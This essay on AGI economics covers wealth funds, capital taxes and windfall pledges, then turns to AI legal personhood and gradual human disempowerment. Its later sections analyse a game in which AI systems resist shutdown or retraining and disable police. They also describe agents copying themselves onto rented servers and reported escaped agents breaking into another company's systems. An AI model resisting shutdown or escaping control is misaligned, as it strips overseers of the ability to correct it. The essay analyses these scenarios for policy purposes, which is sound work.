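| Baseline AGI | Every task within 20 years | Rise slightly, then collapse before the last tasks are automated |
| Aggressive AGI | Every task within 5 years | Collapse after about 3 years |
| A burst, then slower progress | Many tasks at once, the rest gradually | Collapse, then recover and grow |

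After the collapse in the baseline scenario, a worker earns only as much as the computing power that could do the same job, while the economy grows by 18 percent a year.

*Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (Korinek, 2024) describes a race between automation, which lowers wages, and capital accumulation, which raises the value of work that only people can do. Wages can fall if automation moves too fast, even if AI never learns to do everything. A government that waited for AGI before helping workers could therefore be two years late in the aggressive scenario, and one that was sure AGI would never come might still face a collapse in wages.

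The labour share could also hold up because people want other people to do certain things. In slides published by the Bank of England, Korinek lists human connection, sport, art, religion and the oversight of AI. If people spent half their income on human teachers, carers and performers, the labour share would stay near half however cheap everything else became. Trammell and Patel reply that most income could go to capital even if machines didn't take over every job, as long as buyers accepted the machine-made version as a reasonably close substitute. High wages in the remaining jobs would also give inventors a strong reason to automate them.

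### Who owns the capital now

If nearly all income went to the owners of capital, it would matter a great deal who owns capital now. According to Trammell and Patel, about a quarter of Americans have no wealth or owe more than they own. The richest 1 percent of households hold 54 percent of the publicly traded shares that American households own, and the poorest half hold 1 percent.

Many poorer families own a house and little else. Trammell and Patel expect automation to add little to the value of an ordinary house, since nobody can use it to make chips or robots. Much of the gain from automation might go to new private companies that small investors can't buy into. In the United States, private companies' share of corporate capital rose from 8 percent in 2000 to 19 percent recently.

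Trammell and Patel extend an argument by the French economist Thomas Piketty, who holds that wealth concentrates because the rich save more and earn higher returns. They think he was wrong about the past, when abundant capital earned lower returns and raised wages. With full automation this correction would stop, and nearly everything would eventually belong to the people who were richest when AGI arrived, saved the most and invested for the long run, or to their heirs. Poor countries would lose their usual way of catching up, which is to combine imported machines with their own underused labour. Trammell and Patel do not forecast when any of this would happen.

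Their critics object to different parts of this argument. *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?* (Albrecht, 2026) disputes both that the labour share will go to zero and that a global, progressive tax on capital is essentially the only way to prevent extreme inequality. Zvi, in *Dos Capital*, complains that people in these debates often rely on assumptions they haven't stated or even noticed. One reader of the essay replied that AI systems themselves would end up owning most of the capital.

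Trammell and Patel accept that a consumption tax could equalise what people can spend, and that a flat one, with the revenue shared out equally, wouldn't discourage saving. But it would leave ownership concentrated. Their claim that only a capital tax will suffice therefore depends on caring about who controls the wealth as well as who enjoys the income.

The weakest part of the argument is the forecast that labour's share of income would fall close to zero, because nobody knows how much people in a rich economy would pay for human work. But ownership would become a serious problem well before labour's share reached zero.

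### A public fund that grows by one point a year

Suppose that when AGI arrives, a country's output rises from 100 to 200 and the labour share falls from 60 to 10 percent. Wages fall from 60 to 20, while capital income rises from 40 to 180. The country is twice as rich, but its workers have lost two thirds of their pay. To replace the missing 40, a public fund would need

40 ÷ 180 ≈ 22 percent

of all capital income. Suppose also that the government starts the fund today and adds one percentage point a year.

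| AGI arrives in | Fund's share of capital income | Yearly payment | Part of the lost wages replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year 2 | 2% | 3.6 | 9% |
| Year 5 | 5% | 9 | 23% |
| Year 10 | 10% | 18 | 45% |
| Year 15 | 15% | 27 | 68% |
| Year 22 | 22% | 39.6 | 99% |

The same policy, begun on the same day, is nearly sufficient if AGI arrives late but has hardly any noticeable effect if it arrives early. To be ready by year five, the fund's share would have to grow by 4.4 percentage points a year. If AGI never came, a fund with a 22 percent share would still earn 8.8 a year from the country's ordinary capital income of 40, which could help pay for pensions.

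The example leaves out the cost of buying the assets. If capital sells for 15 times its yearly income, all of it is worth 600, and each percentage point costs 6, or 6 percent of national output. Buying 4.4 points a year would cost more than a quarter of output, and no democracy is likely to spend that much based on a forecast.

Delay could make the purchase more expensive. If investors came to expect capital income of 180 and still paid 15 times that, each point would cost 27 instead of 6. The government therefore gets a bargain only if it believes in AGI before the market does. Share prices might rise less than this, though. Trammell and Patel note that prices could even fall, for instance because investors who expected very fast growth wanted higher returns.

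A fund that owns 5 percent of today's companies wouldn't automatically own 5 percent of the companies that build AGI, because some of those may not exist yet. It would also have to keep investing to maintain its share. If it paid out everything it earned while the country's capital grew by 18 percent a year, its share would fall from 5 percent to less than 1 percent within a decade. It would still pay out the same amount, but in an economy five times as large.

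The example also treats workers as one group. If half the population works and the fund pays everyone equally, workers get back only half of each payment.

### What the main proposals would do on different timelines

In July 2026 sixteen Nobel laureates signed a statement, published by the Stanford Digital Economy Lab (2026), calling for urgent preparation for AI's economic effects. Dynan and Elmendorf (2026) studied how several AI scenarios would affect the US federal budget and concluded that policies that work in different scenarios would be especially valuable. The proposals differ greatly in how well they would work across scenarios.

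OpenAI suggested a public wealth fund in April 2026 in *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age*, a set of ideas it calls "early and exploratory". The fund would give every citizen, "including those not invested in financial markets", a stake in AI's growth (quoted in Noema's *OpenAI Proposes A ‘Social Contract’ For The Intelligence Age*). It would invest in AI companies and the wider economy and pay the returns directly to citizens. The Decoder points out that OpenAI doesn't say who would pay for the fund.

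That omission matters most if AGI is near. A fund that has to buy shares with tax revenue grows slowly, but one that receives shares from the companies could be large immediately. Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed giving the public a direct stake in OpenAI, Anthropic and other large AI companies, according to Black Enterprise's *Here's How Tech Leaders Envision The World* (2026). Existing shareholders would bear the cost and would probably resist.

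**Capital accounts** give each person assets. Under a 2025 law, the US government puts $1,000 in an account for every American child born from 2025 to 2028, invested in stock index funds. At a 7 percent return, that becomes about $1,400 after five years and $3,400 after eighteen. An adult who loses a job to AI gets no such account, and an index fund buys an AI company only after it has gone public, when early investors may already have made most of the gain. In May 2026 Governor Gavin Newsom ordered California's officials to explore a broader version, "universal basic capital", according to Savage Minds' *AI Populism Could Redeem the AI Transition*.

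Sharing AGI's profits with citizens is harder for countries without leading AI companies. Mint's *Safety net cue* suggests that India give its citizens small portfolios of shares in state-owned companies and state-aided start-ups. It estimates that paying even 1,000 rupees a month to each adult who earns too little to pay income tax would cost more than 11 trillion rupees a year. The portfolios would be cheaper, but they might give Indians little of AGI's profits if most went to American companies.

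**Taxes on capital** don't require the government to buy anything, so in principle it could introduce one in the year AGI arrived. Suppose that in the earlier example the government taxes wages at 30 percent and capital income at 15 percent. At those rates, its revenue is 24 before AGI and 33 afterwards. To keep its other spending at 24 and replace the lost 40, it would have to raise the capital rate to about 32 percent.

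This gives some support to *Labor-saving technologies 🤝 the welfare state* (Bruenig, 2026), which argues that governments already know how to support people without jobs and that more productive technology makes this easier. At any given time, most Americans don't have a job, among them children, pensioners and full-time carers. Participants in the 26 *Infinite Potential* games that RAND ran between April 2025 and May 2026 were more worried. According to RAND's summary, they feared that income tax revenue would shrink just as demand for public spending surged. Both could be right, because taxable income would be plentiful but governments now tax wages more heavily than capital. RAND recommends emergency fiscal tools that legislators authorise in advance.

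A higher rate would also let AI profits pay for a basic income sooner. *An AI Capability Threshold for Rent-Funded Universal Basic Income* (2025) considers a basic income costing 11 percent of GDP in an economy where no new jobs appear. At present tax levels, AI would have to be about five to six times as productive as existing automation to fund it. Raising the public's share of AI profits from 15 to about 33 percent would halve that requirement. If AI's productivity doubled every two years, the basic income would then be affordable two years earlier.

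Capital can move abroad, however, and AGI would probably speed this up. Trammell and Patel imagine an investor with equal amounts in two countries, one of which raises its tax. If the investor puts all new investment in the other country, that country will hold twice as much of the capital as the first after about a decade at a 5 percent return, or after a year at a 100 percent return. Robot factories also wouldn't need to be near skilled workers. Land can't move, but natural resources, including land, earn only about 5 percent of world income. In the earlier example, even a tax that took all of that income would raise 10, a quarter of the lost wages.

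**Taxes on compute or automation** are easier to aim at AI. Officials can count the chips in large data centres, and the tax might also slow development, which supporters may see as a second benefit besides the revenue. But it would burden a hospital's use of AI as much as a laboratory's, and companies could rent their computing abroad. Santens (2026), in *A 4-Day Workweek, Medicare for All, and the Tax*, reports Brett Hemenway Falk and Gerry Tsoukalas's argument for an automation tax. They think companies are in an automation arms race that none can stop alone, even when they know it will hurt them. Santens would let companies avoid the tax by sharing the gains, for instance through a four-day week at full pay.

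**Windfall pledges** commit a company in advance to give away part of any extraordinary profit. Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues proposed one, the "windfall clause," in 2020. A company that pledged 20 percent of its annual profits above 1 percent of world output (roughly $1.2 trillion) would pay nothing today, but $360 billion a year if its annual profits reached $3 trillion. A company can make the pledge without forecasting when or whether a windfall will come, because it pays only if one does.

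According to Mint, around the start of October 2026 Anthropic committed 5 percent of its shares to a "public benefit fund", and Elon Musk said he intended to give every American child one share in SpaceX. Five percent of one company is a small part of the economy. If Anthropic earned a tenth of all capital income in the example, the fund's portion would be 0.9, compared with 40 in lost wages.

Companies can also renegotiate commitments to share their profits. When OpenAI created a for-profit arm in 2019, it capped its first investors' returns at 100 times their investment and promised everything above that to its non-profit parent. It abandoned the cap when it restructured in October 2025, and the non-profit got about 26 percent of the shares instead. This change is probably better for the non-profit if OpenAI becomes moderately successful, and much worse if OpenAI builds AGI and captures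 enormous profits, the outcome the cap was meant for.

| Proposal | AGI in about 5 years | AGI in about 20 years | AGI never |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fund that buys shares gradually | Replaces about a quarter of lost wages in the example | Replaces nearly all of them | Ordinary investment income |
| Fund that receives shares from companies | Large at once, if owners accept it | May miss newer companies | Modest gain for the public at shareholders' expense |
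| Accounts for children | Small balances, and nothing for adults | Useful to young adults | Ordinary savings |
| Higher tax on capital | Raises enough if the law is ready and capital stays | More time to agree rates with other countries | Discourages investment if the rate rises now |
| Tax on compute | Raises money quickly and may slow AI | Companies may have moved their computing | Burdens useful AI for little revenue |
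| Windfall pledge | Pays if a company that made one wins | The winner may never have made one | Costs almost nothing |

The table supports a mixture of policies. A modest fund and some accounts pay off slowly, while a capital tax that legislators have already drafted could be used if AGI arrives early.

### The DeepMind reviews

Jacobs and Imas (2026), economists at Google DeepMind, evaluated eleven such policies in *Economic Policy for AGI*, a July essay for the company's DeepMind Institute. They used four criteria: whether a policy gives people agency and democratic power, whether it protects their welfare and makes them more resilient, whether it lasts across different scenarios, and whether a government could carry it out. They found some of the policies more feasible than others.

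The criteria can conflict. A cash payment scores well on feasibility, because tax offices already have ways to send money, but it gives people no control over the companies that fund it. Voting shares would give people that control but score poorly on feasibility. Durability across scenarios is the criterion most relevant to uncertain timelines, and it counts against any policy that works only if AGI arrives in a particular decade.

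A longer Google DeepMind paper, also called *Economic Policy for AGI*, assessed 24 policies on work, welfare and tax under conditions ranging from a mild shock up to an economy that no longer needs labour. It recommends a phased strategy built around a negative income tax, with some targeted industrial policy. Under a negative income tax, the tax office pays people with low incomes. If the guarantee were $20,000 and fell by 50 cents for each dollar earned, someone who earned nothing would receive the full amount, someone who earned $10,000 would receive a payment of $15,000, and payments would stop at earnings of $40,000.

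A policy whose payments rise automatically when wages fall suits an uncertain timeline very well, because nobody has to decide whether AGI has arrived. A government would still need a way to fund the payments after most wages had disappeared. The researchers evaluated the policies with a system of several AI agents, so the ranking partly reflects how those agents weighed them. Google would also be among the companies paying any new tax on AI.

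Anthropic's plan, by contrast, expands as unemployment rises. According to Windfall Trust's *Brief #14*, the plan proposes capital accounts and wage insurance now, more generous unemployment insurance if unemployment reaches recession levels, and payments like a basic income, along with new taxes, only if unemployment exceeds any level on record. But Imas and his colleagues expect AI to affect wages before employment. If they are right, wages would be a better trigger, because people could keep their jobs at much lower pay without the plan's last tier taking effect.

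### Would property rights survive, and should they?

All these plans assume that courts would still enforce ownership after AGI. But a state might have less reason to protect small shareholders once it no longer needed their work or taxes.

*Controlling the capital after AGI* (Trammell and Ho, 2026) ranks the proposals by how much control they give citizens. With a basic income, citizens' only control is their vote for the politicians who pay it. A wealth fund also lets the state act as a shareholder and collect dividends wherever the company moves. With personal capital, citizens can vote their own shares. At the extreme, each citizen might hold a switch that could shut down some valuable equipment, much as workers can now strike. Trammell and Ho admit this might sound cartoonish and would be very risky if done badly.

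Alaska shows why control may matter. The state pays residents a yearly dividend from its oil fund, but in 2016 the governor cut it by about half to help close a budget deficit, and the state's supreme court later allowed the cut. But Trammell and Ho also point out that developed countries pay large sums to elderly and disabled people whose labour earns little, so transfers will not inevitably stop when people stop working.

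In *The Politics of Jobless Prosperity*, Hall (2026) is sceptical of redistribution that AI companies offer in advance. He thinks people usually extract social contracts from the powerful, and that voters shut out of a booming economy would be so furious that they might stop the boom. On his account, voters may be the greater threat to existing property rights, before AGI has delivered much.

One argument for protecting property is that fear of seizure deters investment. Suppose an AI project costs 100 and has an even chance of returning 300 or nothing. Its expected return is 150, so investors go ahead. If they think there is a 40 percent chance that the government would seize a successful project, the expected return falls to 90, below the cost, and they don't invest. If they instead know that the government will take 25 percent of any profit, they expect 125 and still invest, and the public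 can expect 25. Fear of seizure is a poor way to slow AI down, even for people who want that, because it deters safe projects along with dangerous ones.

Secure property rights may also help keep the peace. A pension fund in Seoul or Oslo can own shares in American AI companies, so its members gain if those companies succeed. If Washington were likely to confiscate foreigners' shares once AGI arrived, other countries would have more reason to race or sabotage American projects. Within a country, secure property rights protect ordinary savers from a government that wants everything for itself.

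But firm property rights could also let whoever happened to own the right companies when AGI arrived keep that advantage for generations, since others could no longer work their way up. Trammell and Patel expect more wealth to pass into trusts that stop heirs from spending it, which would remove one of the main ways that great fortunes have disappeared. They also think the usual defence of large fortunes would be weaker, because the economy would no longer need to reward hard work and most income would have little to do with merit. The wealthy could also buy political influence and use it to change the rules that were supposed to limit their wealth.

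State ownership of everything would also concentrate power. Trammell and Patel think the main reason to keep private property at all in an automated economy is probably that it can distribute real power widely. They therefore favour taxing large inheritances and adding to small ones, partly because people seem to care less about what they leave to their heirs than about what they will spend themselves. Taxing inheritances should therefore discourage saving less than taxing people's own spending would.

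Hemel (2024), in *Capital Taxation in the Middle of History*, explains why governments find it hard to commit to a tax rate on capital. According to a well-known theorem, the best rate is zero before people have decided how much to save. Once all the saving is done, the best rate is 100 percent, because a tax can't discourage a decision already made. Real governments are always between these two points, with some saving done and some still to come.

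AGI would make the temptation to confiscate wealth much stronger. Once it arrived, a government could conclude that taking the winner's fortune would do no harm. Investors can foresee this, so the risk of later confiscation may reduce investment now.

A government can take a middle course between confiscation and leaving the owners with everything. It can protect people's title to their shares and tell them, years ahead, that it will tax the income from those shares more heavily if most income in the economy starts going to capital.

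### Settling claims before the winners are known

Companies should be most willing to accept such terms before they know who will win. Suppose five companies each have a one-in-five chance of making a profit of 100. A promise to give away 20 of that profit costs each company 4 on average. After the race, the same promise costs the winner 20 and the others nothing, and the winner can afford excellent lawyers to fight it.

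An early settlement might also make companies less inclined to race. In Gan's model of three competing companies, each accepts another month of delay only if it reduces the danger by at least 8.3 percent, mainly because each fears losing the prize. If the companies had pledged half the prize to the public, the half they kept would make up a third of what each still had at stake, down from a half with the full prize. The threshold would then drop to about 5.8 percent, still far above the 0.25 percent under a common rule.

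Norway declared in 1963 that the resources under its continental shelf belonged to the state, before anyone knew what they were worth. Drillers made the first major discovery in 1969. Companies came despite state ownership, even after the government added a special petroleum tax in 1975, and the revenue now supports one of the largest public funds in the world. The comparison with AI is imperfect because the companies couldn't move the oil to a country with lower taxes.

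Countries had more trouble agreeing on claims to the deep seabed. A 1982 treaty declared its minerals the common heritage of mankind and set up an international authority to share the benefits, but the United States and several other industrial countries objected to the terms for mining. Governments rewrote those terms in 1994, but the United States still hasn't ratified the treaty. An early agreement has little force if the countries most likely to gain the resource refuse to join.

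A national government could act without waiting for a treaty by tying its tax on capital income to the labour share. A law could, for instance, raise the tax by half a percentage point for every point the labour share fell below 60 percent. In the example, the share falls by 50 points, so the tax would rise by 25 points and bring in another 45, enough to replace the lost wages. If AGI never came and the share stayed at 60 percent, the tax would not rise.

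Official statisticians already measure the labour share, but the figures arrive late, and owners could disguise profits as salaries to keep the share high. The law would not affect capital that had already left the country, so a government would want agreements with its neighbours. It could negotiate them before AGI arrived, while each country still had some reason to think it might need the others' help.

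## Whether AI systems should have legal standing, and whether people would keep control

People could own shares in every AI company and still lose control of what those companies do. Discussions of this problem use the word "agency" in two ways. The legal sense concerns whether an AI system should have legal personality, as companies already do, which would let it own property, make contracts, and sue and be sued in its own name. The other sense is human agency, which is people's effective power over their own lives and over collective decisions. The two can conflict, because AI systems that gain rights and wealth may leave people with less influence.

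### How the law treats AI systems today

In law, an AI system is a tool that somebody owns. When a company uses software to make a contract, the contract binds the company. Almost every US state has adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act of 1999, which lets two programs form a contract even if nobody reviewed the terms.

Companies also answer for their software's mistakes. In 2024 Air Canada told a Canadian tribunal that its website chatbot was responsible for the wrong advice it had given a passenger about fares, but the tribunal made the airline pay. Since January 2026, California has barred a similar defence. According to National Law Review's *U.S. AI Law* (2026), a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system can't argue that the AI caused the harm autonomously.

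These rules work well when somebody chose to use the AI for roughly the purpose it served. But suppose an AI agent copies itself from its developer's servers onto rented ones and looks for work. It agrees to write a booking system for a small hotel chain in return for $10,000 of computing time. If it delivers the software and the chain refuses to pay, the agent can't sue. The developer, as the agent's owner, might claim the payment despite not knowing about the deal when it was made.

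Suppose the hotels pay, but the software leaks their guests' card numbers and causes losses of $2 million. The hotels can't sue the agent, even if it has earned millions from other customers. They can sue the developer, and California's rule bars the developer from blaming the agent in its defence. But the developer could still argue that it took reasonable care to contain the agent. If the court agreed, the hotels would bear the loss.

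OpenAI's agents did escape in July, though they broke into another company's systems instead of looking for paid work. Legislators could protect the hotels without making the agent a legal person, by requiring developers to pay for such harm even if they had been careful. But that liability wouldn't give the agent any reason to keep its promises, and the best-known argument for AI rights is about giving it one.

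### The case for letting AI systems trade

In *AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026), the law professor Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein argue for giving AI systems rights to make humans safer. Their argument concerns AGI that can carry out long, complex plans on its own, and it doesn't require AI to be conscious.

Suppose such a system shares 40 percent of its owner's goals. A replacement that shared 80 percent would be much more useful, so the owner wants to switch the first one off or retrain it. Either would stop the system from achieving its own goals, so it has a reason to resist. The police and the government would side with the owner, so the system also has a reason to disable them.

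Salib and Goldstein treat this as a game between people and AI systems. For people, "attacking" means switching the AI off, retraining it or taking total control of it. For AI systems, it means permanently stopping people from interfering. The table gives people's result first.

| | AI systems attack | AI systems ignore people |
|---|---|---|
| People attack | 1,000 and 1,000 | 5,000 and 0 |
| People ignore AI systems | 0 and 5,000 | 3,000 and 3,000 |

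This is another prisoner's dilemma, like the one the United States and China may face. Both sides attack and get 1,000, when they could have had 3,000 each. The numbers are invented, and only their order matters. It depends on four assumptions:

- A successful attacker gains the use of the loser's resources.
- Fighting destroys some of what both sides want.
- It is better to attack than to be attacked.
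- Mutual attacks destroy more than an attack by one side.

Some obvious solutions fail in this model. Threatening to punish a disobedient AI adds little deterrence, because the AI already expects people to switch it off. A promise never to switch it off isn't credible, especially if people expect it to become stronger and want to act while they can still win. The two sides can't make an enforceable peace treaty either, because a breach might leave no court to enforce it.

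Salib and Goldstein think ordinary contracts could succeed. An AI system might design a vaccine in exchange for computing time to use as it liked. Both sides would gain, and a court could enforce a bargain of this size. If each trade is worth 3 to each side, 1,667 trades are worth 5,001 to each, slightly more than a successful attack would be. The AI would also need property rights to keep what it earned, and the right to sue anyone who damaged it.

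Even then, peace wouldn't be certain. Each side would do best to cooperate if it expected the other to cooperate, and to attack if it expected the other to attack. One reason to grant rights early is to show AI systems that they can expect cooperation.

### What the argument assumes

The total of 5,001 counts a trade in the distant future as fully as one today. Salib and Goldstein say that discounting future trades would generally just mean that more of them were needed. But if each trade is worth a fixed proportion d less than the one before, even an endless series is worth only

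3 ÷ d

This is more than 5,000 only if d is below 0.06 percent. With one trade a day, cooperation pays if the AI discounts the future by less than about 20 percent a year. With one trade a month, the limit is about 0.7 percent a year. An AI that saw a 5 percent chance each year that people would cancel its rights would therefore cooperate if it traded daily and attack if it traded monthly.

The exact limits mean little, because the payoffs are invented. But the argument requires AI systems that are patient and confident that trade will continue. Rapid progress makes this less likely, since a model that expects its developer to replace it within months has little future trade to protect. The argument also requires that neither side know which trade will be the last. If they knew, each would plan to attack just before it, then just before the previous one, and so on until cooperation collapsed.

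People must also have something to sell. Suppose that in one hour an AI system can either do research worth $100 or repair a server, and that a person needs five hours for the same repair. The AI gains by paying the person anything less than $100 for the repair, because it can spend the hour on research. This is comparative advantage, and it can give people work to sell even when AI is better at everything. Salib and Goldstein accept that it fails if the AI has time to spare, or if the energy and land that keep the person alive would be worth more to another AI.

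The model applies to AI systems of "moderate power", which people can't reliably control but which couldn't easily defeat humanity. People can control weaker systems without giving them rights, and rights would give much stronger systems no reason to cooperate.

Salib and Goldstein also cite evidence that trade promotes peace among people. In one experiment, Israelis who could trade Israeli and Palestinian shares became more likely to vote for peace. This is encouraging, but the European powers traded heavily with one another before they went to war in 1914. The evidence also comes from humans, who, unlike AI systems, cannot copy themselves.

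### Wealth, liability and withdrawal

AI systems with property rights might become richer than people. Suppose they start with a thousandth of people's wealth, and people's wealth grows by 5 percent a year. If the AI systems' wealth grows by 30 percent a year, they catch up after about 32 years. If it doubles every year, they catch up after about 11 years.

Salib and Goldstein reply that wealth would increase the danger only if a moderately powerful system could use it to become overwhelmingly powerful. They would attach duties to the rights. AI systems might have to log how they used their compute, and the law could forbid them to buy weapons or political influence, or to improve themselves without human oversight. People could also keep a way to hurt an attacker, such as an emergency system for crippling the production of advanced AI chips.

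A government that could enforce all these duties might be able to control the AI without giving it rights. Salib and Goldstein conclude that rights would probably reduce the danger overall, but they reach this conclusion largely because conflict without rights is almost certain in their model. Anyone who expects better oversight to keep such systems under control has good reason to reject their conclusion.

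Companies might also use AI personhood to avoid paying for harm. A company could give an AI system $50,000 and let it run a fleet of delivery drones in its own name. If the drones caused $5 million of injuries, the victims could recover only $50,000. Companies already use subsidiaries in a similar way. Legislators could require insurance or keep the developer liable as well, so this risk is more a reason to design AI personhood carefully than to rule it out.

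Withdrawing the rights could be harder. Salib and Goldstein admit that granting them might create a "point of no return", because AI systems would become part of everyday life. They expect people to override the rights anyway if AI did something frightening enough. They are probably right, but this weakens their main argument. An AI that expects people to cancel its rights in a crisis has less reason to rely on them, so making the rights easy to withdraw makes the policy more likely to fail, even though it is safer if the policy does fail.

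*Against Coercion* (2026) proposes giving AI systems an inalienable right to own their weights and the compute they need to exist. Taken literally, this would make it very hard to shut down a dangerous system lawfully. The proposal leaves open which systems would qualify and how to count copies. If an AI owed money and then made a million copies of itself, a court would have to decide which of them owed the debt.

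*AI Rights with an Off-Switch* (2026) argues that courts could balance AI rights against human ones, as they already do when people's rights conflict. *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* (2025) adds that people could take an AI offline for a while without harming it permanently. A judge could therefore allow an immediate suspension and hear the arguments afterwards. But suspension works only if someone can still switch the system off, which would be difficult if it had copied itself elsewhere.

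### State laws against AI personhood

Legislators in twelve American states have introduced bills since 2022 to deny AI personhood, consciousness or both, according to *Can AI be conscious in Ohio*, an analysis on the Effective Altruism Forum. Four states have passed such bills.

| State | Status | What the law or bill does |
|---|---|---|
| Idaho | Law since 2022 | Denies personhood to AI, animals, environmental elements and objects |
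| North Dakota | Law since 2023 | Denies AI personhood |
| Utah | Law since 2024 | Denies personhood to AI, land, bodies of water, plants and weather |
| Tennessee | Law since April 2026 | Excludes AI, algorithms, software, hardware and machines from the word "person" |
| Oklahoma | Passed the House in 2026, stalled in the Senate | Denies personhood to AI and other nonhuman objects |
| Ohio | In a House committee since October 2025 | Denies AI personhood, property, marriage and company leadership |
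| Missouri, South Carolina, Washington | Bills pending in June 2026 | Deny personhood to AI and other nonhuman things |

FastDemocracy, a site that tracks legislation, records Tennessee's law. The Oklahoma sponsor, Cody Maynard, told HPPR that he might bring back some of his ideas (*Oklahoma holding back on AI regulations amid Trump's order*, 2026). Ohio's bill will lapse if the legislature doesn't pass it by the end of 2026.

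Most sponsors worry about liability. Ohio's Thad Claggett told Route Fifty that courts must hold the human responsible, "not some machine that somebody hid behind" (*What's in Ohio's proposal banning AI personhood*, 2025). Claggett's bill would make users of AI liable and prevent AI systems from bearing liability (Strohacker, *H.B. 469 Bill Analysis*, 2025). Other bills had little to do with AI. Washington's followed a local vote to give a river legal rights and covered AI along with atmospheric gases and astronomical objects.

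The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026) objects that none of these laws and bills has an expiry date or a procedure for scientific review. It proposes that they lapse after ten years unless legislators renew them, or that a major scientific assessment trigger a review. It also cites a survey of 582 AI researchers, whose median estimate was a 25 to 30 percent chance that AI would have some kind of inner experience within a decade.

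The essay overstates the problem when it says the laws close the question permanently. Legislators can repeal them by an ordinary vote, though an expiry date would still be a simple improvement. The laws also do more than their main purpose requires, since California dealt with companies that blame their AI without deciding whether a machine could ever be conscious or a person.

Bans on AI personhood might also leave a loophole. The legal scholar Shawn Bayern argued in 2014 that someone could set up a limited liability company, bind it to follow a program's decisions and then withdraw. The program would in effect control a company with all the usual rights. Courts might not accept this arrangement. Ohio's ban on AI leading companies addresses it more directly than Tennessee's definition of a person does.

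### How people could lose control without a takeover

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that people could lose control even if AI systems never tried to seize power. People influence governments and companies deliberately, by voting, striking and choosing what to buy. They also have influence because governments and companies need them. A government needs workers to pay taxes, soldiers to defend it and citizens who mostly obey the law without being forced. Even a dictator needs police who will follow orders. Companies need workers, who spend their wages on what companies sell.

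Suppose a government could save 10 a year by cutting schools but would eventually lose 15 a year in tax because workers would be less skilled. It would then have a financial reason to keep the schools, whatever ministers think of education. If AI did most of the work and the tax loss fell to 1, cutting the schools would save a net 9 a year, and voters would be the only obstacle.

Kulveit and colleagues compare this to states that live on oil revenue. Their rulers depend less on taxpayers and can buy the loyalty of the army and the elite, so citizens have less influence. AI could reduce that influence further by replacing soldiers and officials. Governments are restrained by the possibility that soldiers will refuse to fire on a crowd, as they sometimes do. Automated forces might not refuse, and AI surveillance could help a government break up protests before they grew.

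People could lose control without anyone intending it. A company that insists on human decisions may lose customers to one that lets AI decide faster, and governments face similar pressure because they fear falling behind their rivals. As AI companies become richer, they can also influence the laws and public opinion that might otherwise have restrained them.

At first, people might be richer than ever while controlling a shrinking share of the economy. In the worst case, AI systems would outbid them for land and energy, and people would struggle to afford necessities. Kulveit and colleagues think that this loss of influence could become irreversible and that nobody has a plausible plan to prevent it.

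Giving AI systems rights wouldn't prevent people from losing control and might make it more likely. Even if trade stayed peaceful and people benefited from every contract they made with an AI, they could lose control as AI systems came to own more and more of the economy.

### Can voters and owners stay in charge?

The main reply is that people don't have to be useful to keep control. Shareholders appoint the boards of companies where they have never worked. Pensioners vote, and governments pay them generously. If AI did all the work, citizens could still elect the government and own the companies, perhaps through a public wealth fund.

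Norway gives this reply some support. It was a democracy long before it found large amounts of oil, and it has remained one, while many states that grew rich on oil before they had strong elections are still autocracies. So democratic institutions may survive oil wealth if they exist before it arrives. But Norwegians still work and pay taxes, so their government still depends on them. Pensioners are an imperfect example too, because they live among workers who expect to grow old and who can strike, whereas after AGI perhaps nobody could strike effectively.

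Votes and shares also give people little control if they can't understand what they are deciding. Kulveit and colleagues expect politicians to ask AI which laws to pass, how to write them and what existing laws mean. That could leave elected politicians in charge only in name. But an honest AI adviser could help an ordinary voter understand a tax bill that hardly anyone reads today. The effect on people's control depends largely on whether they can check the advice and who controls the adviser.

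*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises the theory for assuming that AI would progress without interruption while people lost power, when millions of angry voters might stop that progress. This objection is strongest if people become poorer. If they become richer while losing influence, they may see no reason to protest until it is too late.

People won't inevitably lose control, but they can defend their votes and property more easily while governments still need their work and cooperation.

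### Which choices can wait for AGI

Salib and Goldstein would rather give AI systems rights too early than too late. They suggest granting them once AI can reliably use the rights for its own benefit, and certainly before people can no longer control it. An early grant is more convincing because people make it when they don't have to.

Full property rights would be hard to take back, though, so a government that found this argument plausible could start with a trial. A human trustee could hold a small, capped fund for an AI system and carry out its contracts, under a law that expired after three years. The trial would be a weaker signal than full property rights, but it would give some evidence about whether AI systems keep their bargains.

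| Choice | Can it wait for AGI? | How hard is it to reverse? |
|---|---|---|
| Make people or companies pay for harm done by AI | No, because AI agents already cause harm | Easy |
| Ban AI personhood | Yes | Fairly easy, especially with an expiry date |
| Try a few AI contracts | Yes, but an early trial gives earlier evidence | Easy if the trial is small |
| Give AI systems full property rights | Only until people can no longer reliably control AI, if Salib and Goldstein are right | Hard once people depend on businesses that AI owns |
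| Give AI systems the vote | Yes | Perhaps impossible, because the new voters could block repeal |
| Limit the replacement of soldiers and police by AI | No | Easy to relax a limit, but hard to restore human forces |

Voting rights are especially dangerous because an AI system that could copy itself could also multiply its votes.

Governments can replace soldiers and police with machines a few units at a time, giving a sensible reason for each step without ever making a public decision about the overall change. In November, Trump and Xi reportedly agreed that humans should be involved in military decisions that use AI. But one officer who approves the actions of a thousand machines is easier to pressure or replace than a thousand soldiers. Legislators could require a minimum number of people in the units that a government might use against its own citizens. This rule would require few changes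 today, because people still fill nearly all those jobs.
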